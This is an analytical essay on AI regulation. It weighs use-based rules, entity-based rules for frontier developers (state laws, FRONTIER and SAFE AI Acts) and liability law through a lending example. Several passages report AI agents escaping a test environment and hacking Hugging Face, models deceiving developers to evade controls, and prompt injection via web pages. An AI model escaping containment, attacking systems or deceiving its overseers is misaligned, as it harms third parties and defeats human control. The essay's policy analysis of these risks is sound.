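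A supermarket chain might buy a program to rank job applicants even though it has never trained a model and may employ nobody who understands one. Under HB 1709, the chain would have had to assess the program, and so would every other large employer that bought it. If an assessment takes 40 hours and each company does one, five developers would spend 200 hours in total, while 10,000 deployers would spend 400,000. Much of the deployers' work would repeat the same facts about the same product.

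A supporter of use rules can reply that applicants miss out on jobs at the supermarket, so a law that protects them has to apply to the supermarket. The duplication is also avoidable. Colorado's new law requires the developer to write the technical documentation once and pass it to every deployer, which leaves the supermarket responsible mainly for notices, records and human review. This is much cheaper, but the supermarket no longer has to check whether its own use of the program discriminates.

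Texas legislators dropped HB 1709 in favour of a narrower law, HB 149. For private companies, HB 149 mostly bans intentional misconduct, such as deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully. Texas and Colorado have both given up a general duty on businesses to prevent discrimination by AI, and the EU has postponed its high-risk duties by at least a year. Broad rules on uses have been hard to keep in place, and there is almost no evidence about how well they would work.

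### The loan under a use law

In the lending case, the EU Act treats the lender's agent as high-risk because it evaluates people who want to borrow, and the agent can't be exempt because it profiles them. For this classification, it doesn't matter that the lender's model is above the compute thresholds and the broker's is below them. The software firm that built the agent is the provider, and from December 2027 the firm would have to check the agent's data for bias and test the agent before selling it.

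The 2026 amendments make that check easier. If most people in the districts with worse terms belong to one ethnic group, the firm may need data on ethnicity to see the pattern. Data protection law normally restricts the use of such data, but the amended Act lets providers and deployers use it, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias when other data is not enough. The firm would have no duty to run the check if it had put the agent on the market before the deadline and left its design unchanged.

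The broker's agent is harder to classify because it bargains over the terms but might not evaluate anyone's credit. The law firm Freshfields describes draft Commission guidelines under which a part of a multi-agent system stays outside the high-risk category only if it is truly separable and does purely procedural or preparatory work. It is unclear how this would apply to an agent that another company runs for the other side of the deal.

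In Colorado, applicants would learn that the lender uses an automated system. Refused applicants would get an explanation and could ask for human review. Borrowers who got a loan on worse terms than similar borrowers were offered would have these rights only if the difference seriously limited their access to credit, so an interest rate half a point higher might not count. Because each explanation would cover one applicant, it would not reveal unfairness that shows up only when someone compares the districts. The 2024 law would have required the lender to guard against such a pattern, but under the new law the attorney general, a bank regulator or an applicant who sues will probably have to make the comparison.

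## The case for regulating the companies that develop AI

Ball and Ramakrishnan think some of the worst risks from advanced AI come from the way a developer runs its business, so they want the law to cover the company as a whole, which they call entity-based regulation. A fair-lending rule doesn't govern how an AI developer vets its staff, guards its research or uses models it hasn't released, and a rule for each large model covers these things only in part. Their proposal is meant only for the most advanced developers, which they estimate to be five to ten firms in the United States.

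### Dangers inside the company

Suppose a developer finds a far better way to train models but guards the method badly. A foreign government steals it and trains powerful models of its own. The developer could have caused this problem even if it had tested and secured every model it owns. To regulate dangerous algorithms directly, legislators would have to describe them in advance, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the description might reveal the secret.

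A developer might also fail to properly vet a new employee who then sabotages its internal safety systems, or its managers might quietly abolish a procedure meant to prevent this. Testing the company's models wouldn't reveal either failure.

Some of the danger comes from what a developer does with a model before anyone else can use it. If a developer uses a powerful model to trade on the financial markets for its own profit, the risk depends partly on the model and partly on the developer's trading strategies, staff and other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule on the use of AI in trading could address some of this risk.

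In their last example, the developer's best model can carry out long projects on its own but contains no unpublished data about making biological weapons. A second, much weaker model does contain some. Each looks acceptable when an evaluator tests it alone, but together they could do what neither could do by itself. A law that covers only models above a compute threshold may not require anyone to examine the weaker one.

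These cases are hypothetical, and a well-drafted law on models could cover parts of them. For example, the EU already requires providers of the most capable models to secure the computers that hold them and to assess the risks the models pose. The stolen training method is the clearest gap, because a thief can take it without accessing a model.

### Why a developer is more like a bank than a drug company

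American law regulates medicines one product at a time. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, this suits an industry whose methods change little from year to year. A pill that has left the factory also doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later. A bank, by contrast, provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Much of banking law therefore applies to the bank itself, with duties that depend on features such as its size.

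A developer that runs its model on its own servers can retrain it or loosen its filters at any time. Attackers also keep looking for new prompts that get past the model's safeguards, or hide instructions on web pages that an agent will read. A model that passed its tests in March may therefore be unsafe in June, even if its parameters haven't changed.

The comparison with banks is weaker for a developer that publishes its model's parameters, because the developer no longer controls the copies that others have downloaded. Bank supervisors can also check whether a bank holds enough capital to absorb its losses, and there is no agreed equivalent for an AI company. The comparison is a good argument for supervising developers continuously, but it gives regulators little idea of what to measure.

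### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote a sample clause defining which companies such a law would cover. It would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must involve training models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better.

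A bank that spent $1.2 billion on software to detect card fraud would not be covered, because the software does only one job. A new AI company that spent nothing last year but has budgeted $1.5 billion for this year would be covered from the start. The spending threshold is only illustrative, and legislators could choose another or count only spending on computing power.

One reason to base regulation on a company's spending rather than on training compute is that AI companies change more slowly than their methods. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when given more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A compute threshold at that level would have missed it. A spending trigger would cover everything a developer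 builds, including small models, if the developer spends enough.

A spending trigger also gives developers no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities in their models, because it applies whatever they find. A law that applied only to developers that had found such an ability would give them a reason not to look.

The trigger determines which companies the law covers, but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a lighter option in which companies report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models, and report big decisions in between. The regulator then wouldn't have to decide what counts as a new model. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest version would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspections. Ball and Ramakrishnan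 don't choose among these options, partly because they may disagree with each other about the details.

### If a company splits itself up

A company that spends $1.5 billion a year on research could divide the work among three subsidiaries that spend $500 million each, none of which would cross the $1 billion threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that lawyers have long dealt with this trick. Banking regulators can treat companies under common control as one, and labour law has a test for whether several businesses are really a single employer. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding the owners responsible when they use a company as a shell. A regulator could likewise add up the three subsidiaries' spending. It would also easily notice an attempt to evade the law, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

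This is a convincing answer for subsidiaries, but accountants could still argue about what counts as research. If a company pays $1.6 billion for computing power and uses half to train models and half to answer customers' questions, only $800 million is research spending. That is under the threshold, but a slightly different division of the bill could put it over. Two independent companies that share a project's cost are also harder to deal with, because they have no common owner.

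### If small companies can build dangerous models

The other, more serious objection is that as better algorithms cut the cost of training, many small companies may be able to produce a dangerous ability that only the richest can produce today. A startup could then build a model that helps people make pathogens while spending far less than the amount that triggers regulation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation might be inadequate in such a world, but argue that it would still be necessary because the leading companies would continue to create risks of their own. For instance, the most capable models might be better at deceiving the people who train them or at carrying out an attack without human help.

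They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of companies had such models, a second set of company rules might work for a while. After that, governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close international cooperation. They most firmly endorse a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI. Those defences would probably rely on frontier models, which is another reason to regulate the companies that make those models.

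Compute thresholds have the same problem, and measuring money instead of arithmetic doesn't solve it.

### Three state laws that combine models and companies

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law with thresholds for both the model and the company. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with a federal proposal. All three state laws use the same thresholds: 10^26 operations for a frontier model, and $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties. New York amended its law in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

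In all three states, some duties apply to every company that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue. These companies must report on new or substantially modified models and on critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

Other duties depend on the company's revenue. New York and Illinois require the same kind of safety framework from large developers as California does. The framework must cover the developer's use of its own models, and the developer must review it every year. New York and Illinois also require a large developer to keep the state informed about its ownership. Illinois adds independent audits, which will be annual and start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Developers nationwide may need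 auditors sooner, because a White House body called the SI Force has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire some, as Hashim and colleagues report.

The revenue test applies only to a company that has already trained a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this sort of combination could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold. Suppose one company spends $3 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but has nothing to sell yet. The state laws would give it only the lighter duties. Suppose another company earns $10 billion a year and spends $2 billion developing many models, none of which took more than 5 × 10^25 operations. The state laws wouldn't cover it at all. The $1 billion spending trigger would cover both companies in full.

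The state laws also cover only some of the dangers inside a company. Their frameworks address internal use and the security of model parameters, but not the theft of training methods. FPF notes that the states' definition of a critical safety incident depends on actual harm, such as death or injury, though it includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. A developer might therefore have nothing to report if thieves had copied a model's parameters but not yet hurt anyone with them.

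### Who decides what is safe enough

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on the approach the state laws share, which is to require companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. It points to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

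The problem is that each company writes its own framework. One developer might promise not to release a model if outside experts find that it could help an amateur make a pathogen, while another promises only to consider the experts' findings. The second promise is weaker and easier to keep, but an auditor could truthfully report that both companies follow their frameworks.

In September 2026, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory standards set by the government. They argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding rules, and cited whistleblower accounts and a summer of incidents involving multiple AI agents.

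Publication lets outsiders compare companies' promises, which is useful early on, while regulators are still learning what a good promise looks like. But it gives regulators no way to reject a bad promise. A government standard would give them one later, provided they have enough expertise to write it and keep it up to date.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has been considering a more elaborate version of the states' approach. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor, Florida Republican Scott Franklin, said "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

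The July bill divided developers into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A company had to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to enter the first tier. Its finances then determined whether it moved up.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
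| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its safety measures are good enough |

This bill comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal than any of the state laws do. One billion dollars over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of their sample figure. Because the period is three years, a company can't leave the tier by cutting its budget for a few months. The bill also counts a company's affiliates with it, which deals with the case of the three subsidiaries. But it keeps the compute threshold as the first step, and a company with almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

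The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. But if dangerous abilities spread to smaller companies, the official would need to lower the thresholds.

The July bill's emergency powers apply to individual models. If the Commerce Secretary found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

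The power over internal use closes a gap in laws that apply only when a company releases a model, but using it still depends on someone noticing the danger. The organisation assessing a very large developer would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but smaller developers would have no such assessor.

The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. It was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the original, has since revised the bill, which now leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills. It would set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous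 models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would give the government a much larger role inside AI companies. It is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. She calls the bill a floor, so states could adopt stronger protections.

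Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts leave the testing to independent organisations.

Evaluators on site could notice things that an outside tester would miss, such as a weak security procedure or an unreleased model that staff have started using for research. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons. But evaluators with that much access would learn valuable secrets, and a spy or disgruntled employee among them could do great damage. The government would have to vet them at least as carefully as it expects the companies to vet their own staff. Evaluators might also become too friendly with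 the people they supervise.

Unlike the other two bills, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The office could instead require limits on what goes into developing models, and it could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people directing the work.

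Rules that examine one model at a time can't easily limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and each passes its safety tests but is much more capable than the last. A regulator reviewing any one model might find no reason to object. A limit on growth applies to the company's whole research programme, so it can slow the increase in capabilities even if every model passes its tests.

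Limits on inputs would be easier to check than limits on capabilities. For example, if a company agreed to no more than triple its training compute in a year, an evaluator could inspect its records. Better algorithms could still make the next model far more capable without more compute. A limit on capabilities would address that, but only if the regulator and the company agreed on how to measure capabilities. Neither limit would slow a competitor outside American jurisdiction.

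Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three but think its biggest problem is how long it would take to start. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, companies could continue the rapid improvement the law is meant to slow, unless the Secretary declared an emergency.

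### The loan under a company law

Suppose the developer of the lender's model spends $4 billion a year on AI research and earns more than that from its products. The $1 billion spending trigger covers it, and it has the heavier duties under the three state laws. The developer of the broker's model spends $1.2 billion a year on many models, none trained with more than 10^26 operations. The spending trigger covers it too, but the state laws don't. The lender, the broker and the software firm that built the lending agent don't develop general-purpose models, so no version of the law covers them.

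The two developers might have to publish safety frameworks, protect their research and report what they learn about their models. Applicants from the districts with worse terms would gain little, because the frameworks the state laws require are about catastrophic risk.

Continuous supervision could help if the problem came from a change the developer made. For example, an update might have caused the lender's model to rate those districts as bad risks. Tests run before the model's release wouldn't show this. A company with a duty to monitor its models might find the problem, though again only if the law required it to look for unfair treatment.

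If the lender is a bank, a supervisor already regulates it as a company. That supervisor could ask for the loan records and compare the districts, which neither developer can do without the lender's data. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that even in banking, consumer protection laws supplement the rules for the institution as a whole.

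## The case for holding deployers and users responsible

In the lending case, the laws on AI companies don't cover the lender because it doesn't train models. But the lender decided to let an agent negotiate loans, and it earns the interest. People who want to hold deployers and users responsible base their argument on that decision. A bank is responsible when a loan officer treats applicants unfairly, and they think it should be equally responsible when its software does.

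The law already governs people and organisations. Like the conduct rules that a16z prefers, it doesn't have to mention AI, so courts can apply it to tools invented after it was passed. Holding deployers responsible also keeps the profits and losses from automation with the same organisation. A lender that kept the savings while someone else paid for the mistakes would have a reason to automate work that its software does badly.

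Punishing the software is useless because it has no money to pay damages and prison cannot deter it. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that AI systems currently have no recognised legal status. LawAI proposes giving agents legal duties without rights, so that a court could find that an agent had broken the law. A person or company with money would still have to compensate the victim.

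If a model can't be held responsible for harm, the law still has to determine which people are liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, agrees that models cannot bear legal responsibility, but it blames catastrophic harm on the people who designed, trained and released the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also told Congress that AI will be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules. Under existing law, a victim can sue on several grounds, each of which requires different proof.

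### Negligence

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss of a kind that was foreseeable. American judges sometimes test what is reasonable with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a yearly audit of a lending agent costs $40,000 and cuts the chance of a $1 million loss to borrowers from 10 percent to 2 percent. The audit prevents an expected loss of $80,000, so a lender that skips it has been careless by this test.

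The best-known negligence case about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. The airline's chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. This was false, and the airline refused the refund. The chatbot had linked to another page of the airline's website that gave the correct policy.

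Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had to prove that the statement was untrue, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that relying on it was reasonable and had cost money. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

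The decision binds no other court, and the case was easy because Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement and could compare it with the airline's written policy. A loan applicant who gets a bad interest rate has no similar evidence to show a judge.

### Product liability

A claimant can also sue the company that supplied the system. Under product liability law, the claimant must show that the company sold a product, that the product was defective when it left the company's control, and that the defect caused the injury. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing mistake, a dangerous design or a missing warning. The seller is liable for a manufacturing mistake no matter how careful it was. For a dangerous design, many American courts also require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury.

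Someone suing an AI developer might have to prove that different training data or a better filter would have stopped the harmful output, and the evidence is on the developer's computers. Courts are also unsure whether a model is a product, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers take advantage of the uncertainty. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

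The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems, with developers as the main defendants. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could be liable for modifying a system without authorisation or misusing it, but could otherwise seek dismissal from the case if the developer was available and solvent. This reverses the usual argument for deployer responsibility by making the deployer something like a backup defendant.

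A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data, but not a borrower whose only loss is a higher interest rate.

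### Agency law

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This rule comes from agency law, which governs people (agents) who perform tasks that others (principals) delegate to them. To make a principal pay, a claimant generally has to show that the agent committed a wrong while acting on the principal's behalf and under its control, and that the act fell within the agent's job or authority.

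An employer is liable for an employee's mistake at work even if the employer was careful. This rule is awkward to apply to software, because only a person can commit a legal wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A deployer is therefore responsible for a program roughly as a driver is responsible for a car, so the victim may have to prove that the deployer was careless. Unless courts extend the employer's rule to software, a company could reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with an AI agent.

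Agency law has already helped a claimant sue a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

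American employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let *Mobley v. Workday* continue on the theory that Workday was an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. A company that sells spreadsheet software wouldn't qualify, even if an employer used the software to sort applicants. The alleged agent in *Mobley* is a company, so the court didn't have to decide whether software can be an agent.

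In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The order did not decide whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. If Mobley's theory succeeds, employers will still be responsible for their hiring, but a vendor whose product makes the decisions will share the legal risk.

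### Where agency law fits AI agents

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, finds in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agency law and the economics of delegation can teach lawmakers a good deal about what can go wrong with AI agents. An agent often knows things its principal doesn't. Instructions never cover everything, so the agent needs discretion and may use it in ways the principal would have rejected. Its loyalty can also be in doubt. For example, an AI travel agent built by a company that earns commission from hotels may not look for the cheapest room. An AI agent can also pass work to other agents, as a human contractor can.

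The usual ways of managing employees work less well on AI agents. An employer can offer a loan officer a bonus for good work, monitor the officer's decisions, and dismiss or sue an officer who cheats. An AI agent doesn't respond to money or the threat of a lawsuit as a person does. It may act too quickly and too often for anyone to follow, and its reasons can be impossible to interpret. Replacing it may not help either, since the replacement could be another copy of the same model.

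Kolt concludes that governments and companies need new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make AI agents' activities visible and to assign liability for them. Agency law supports holding the person who delegates a task responsible for the result, but it gives that person little control over it.

The principal can also be hard to identify. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes how blame could fall on a model's developer, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed an agent, and the user who gave it a task. A human employee usually has one employer and one set of instructions, but the lending agent is trained by its developer, configured by the software firm and given orders by the lender.

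### Hacking that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, about a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so nobody had to divide the blame between developer and deployer, but the law was still unclear.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said the statute wasn't the right basis for charges. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, thought prosecutors might have a case after several such incidents, because companies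 now know what their agents can do. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

Three proposals from late 2026 would close the gap by making different people liable. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Under Hawley's plan, AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A Chinese-language news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, adds that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

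A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A developer could have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. This is strict liability, which courts already apply to activities such as blasting with explosives. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.

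| Proposal | Who pays | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Operators and developers | Hacking by agents, after reckless deployment or a failure to install reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | A model's unintended actions against third parties |

Suppose a retailer tells its purchasing agent to get a competitor's price list by any means necessary, and the agent breaks into the competitor's network. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the retailer would probably be liable for giving a reckless order, and the developer would be liable only if its safeguards were poor. The CLAIM Act could make the developer liable even if its safeguards were good. Under the SAFE AI Act, lawyers might argue over whether the break-in was unintended, since the retailer had invited something like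 it.

The Hawley-Murphy bill is the only one of the three that expressly addresses the deployer's part in the harm. But it covers only hacking, and under its negligence-like test for developers, victims would have to prove what happened inside an AI company. The other two proposals ease that burden by giving deployers less reason to fear liability. Existing negligence law could still make a careless deployer pay, but a victim who can recover everything from a rich developer has little reason to sue anyone else.

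*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shifting responsibility towards users. Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, nobody could sue them in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, over a customer's misuse of their models. The victim could still sue the customer, but would get nothing if the customer was a criminal with no assets. The quality of the certification would therefore be very important. The immunity wouldn't cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws, such as discrimination claims.

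### The duties of deployers and overseers in the EU

The EU AI Act gives deployers duties before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much.

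Article 26 requires the deployer of such a system to follow the provider's instructions and put people with the necessary competence, training and authority in charge of oversight. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when the system makes or helps make certain decisions about them, including credit decisions.

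The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so it doesn't need a separate process for AI.

The two articles depend on each other. A lender can't assign someone to override an agent if the software firm provided no way to do it, and an override button is of little use if the employee responsible for it has 30 seconds per application and a target to meet. Even in good conditions, overseers may not catch errors. Once the duties apply, breaking them will lead mainly to fines, not compensation. The Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI sue for negligence, but dropped it in 2025. An injured person will have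 to rely on national law, where the lender's missing logs or untrained overseer could serve as evidence of carelessness.

### If a lawsuit comes too late or never comes

The main objection to relying on liability is that courts act only after someone has been hurt. Supporters reply that a deployer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and can choose the cheapest way to do so without waiting for a regulator. This works only if victims sue, they can prove their case and the defendant can pay, and any of these conditions can fail.

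Victims rarely sue over small losses. If a lending agent overcharges 10,000 borrowers by $60 each, the lender gains $600,000, but no single borrower will hire a lawyer for $60. A claim can become worthwhile if the borrowers sue together in a class action or a public official sues on their behalf. The AI LEAD Act, for example, would let state attorneys general bring cases, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. But the borrowers or the official would first have to notice the overcharge.

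Proving a claim is hard even when the losses are large. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims of AI catastrophes can't prove negligence if the relevant choices are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". It wants strict liability for frontier developers because it considers their work, like storing explosives, dangerous even with reasonable care. Under strict liability, victims would not have to show what the developer did wrong, but they would still have to show that its model caused the harm. That could be difficult if an attacker ran a downloaded copy or used several models.

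Strict liability can also make companies look for better precautions. Under negligence law, a developer that takes the precautions its industry considers reasonable usually isn't liable, so it gains little from inventing better ones. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm, so it saves money whenever it prevents some. But a careful company may have to pay for accidents it could do little to prevent, and might decide not to offer a useful product. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified to the Senate, suggested a narrower version covering developers and deployers when AI-related cyber incidents cause serious injury or death, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

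Neither rule works well if the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a company worth $200 million runs a system that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. A precaution costing $5 million a year would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000:

- expected damage prevented: 0.009 × $10 billion = $90 million a year
- expected saving to the company: 0.009 × $200 million = $1.8 million a year.

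The precaution gives society benefits worth 18 times its cost, but the company loses money by taking it because bankruptcy limits the company's losses to its assets.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. An insurer that might have to pay $10 billion would charge a higher premium to a company without the precaution, so the company would have a reason to take it. But insurers need records of past accidents to estimate the odds, and there are few for AI catastrophes. Since January 2026, many American insurers have been able to use standard forms that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A law requiring cover that nobody would sell would in effect ban the activity.

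Weil has proposed using lawsuits to address risks too large to insure. If a system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the possible disaster. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. This depends on smaller accidents happening before a disaster. There might be none before the release of a pathogen, and no payment afterwards would undo the deaths.

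Liability therefore works much better for harms like a false statement about an airfare than for harms like someone making a pathogen with a model's help. For the second kind, it can at most supplement rules that apply before any harm occurs.

### The loan under liability law

The lender is bound by the loan terms even though no employee approved them. Almost every American state has adopted a statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract for their owners without a person reviewing the terms. The lender is the natural defendant, since it is a party to each loan, and it also has the loan records.

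An applicant from one of the affected districts would first have to learn that others got better terms, perhaps from a journalist's published comparison of the districts. If the loans are mortgages, the applicant could then sue under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a claimant can win under that law by proving unequal effects on, for example, an ethnic group, without proving intent. But the claimant has to identify a policy of the defendant that caused those effects. The lender might say that it had no policy on districts and that its agent simply bargained with the broker's agent.

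The applicant could answer that using the agent without checking its results was itself a policy. No court has settled whether that argument is enough. The parties might also disagree about what the lender should have checked. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, so the lender could pass one test and fail another. Federal regulators may not help, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone.

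The applicant could also sue the broker. If the broker works for the applicants, it owes them a duty of care, which it could breach if its AI agent accepts poor terms for people from certain districts. The applicant could also follow Mobley and sue the software firm as the lender's legal agent, though lending laws define who is responsible differently from employment laws. The lender could blame the broker's AI agent for bargaining badly, the broker could blame the lender's for making bad offers, and both could question what the developers had put into the models.

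A judge can divide the damages among several careless companies. But if the lender and the broker each tested their own agent, found nothing wrong and could not reasonably have predicted what the two would do together, the applicants would lose a negligence claim against either company.

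## The case for regulating the whole system, including dealings between agents

If the lender and the broker each test their own agent and find nothing wrong, a law that examines one product or one company at a time may never address the cause of the unequal loans. People who want to regulate the whole system expect many cases like this. They think risk depends on how the model, the software around it, the staff and the surroundings interact, so someone has to test and monitor them together.

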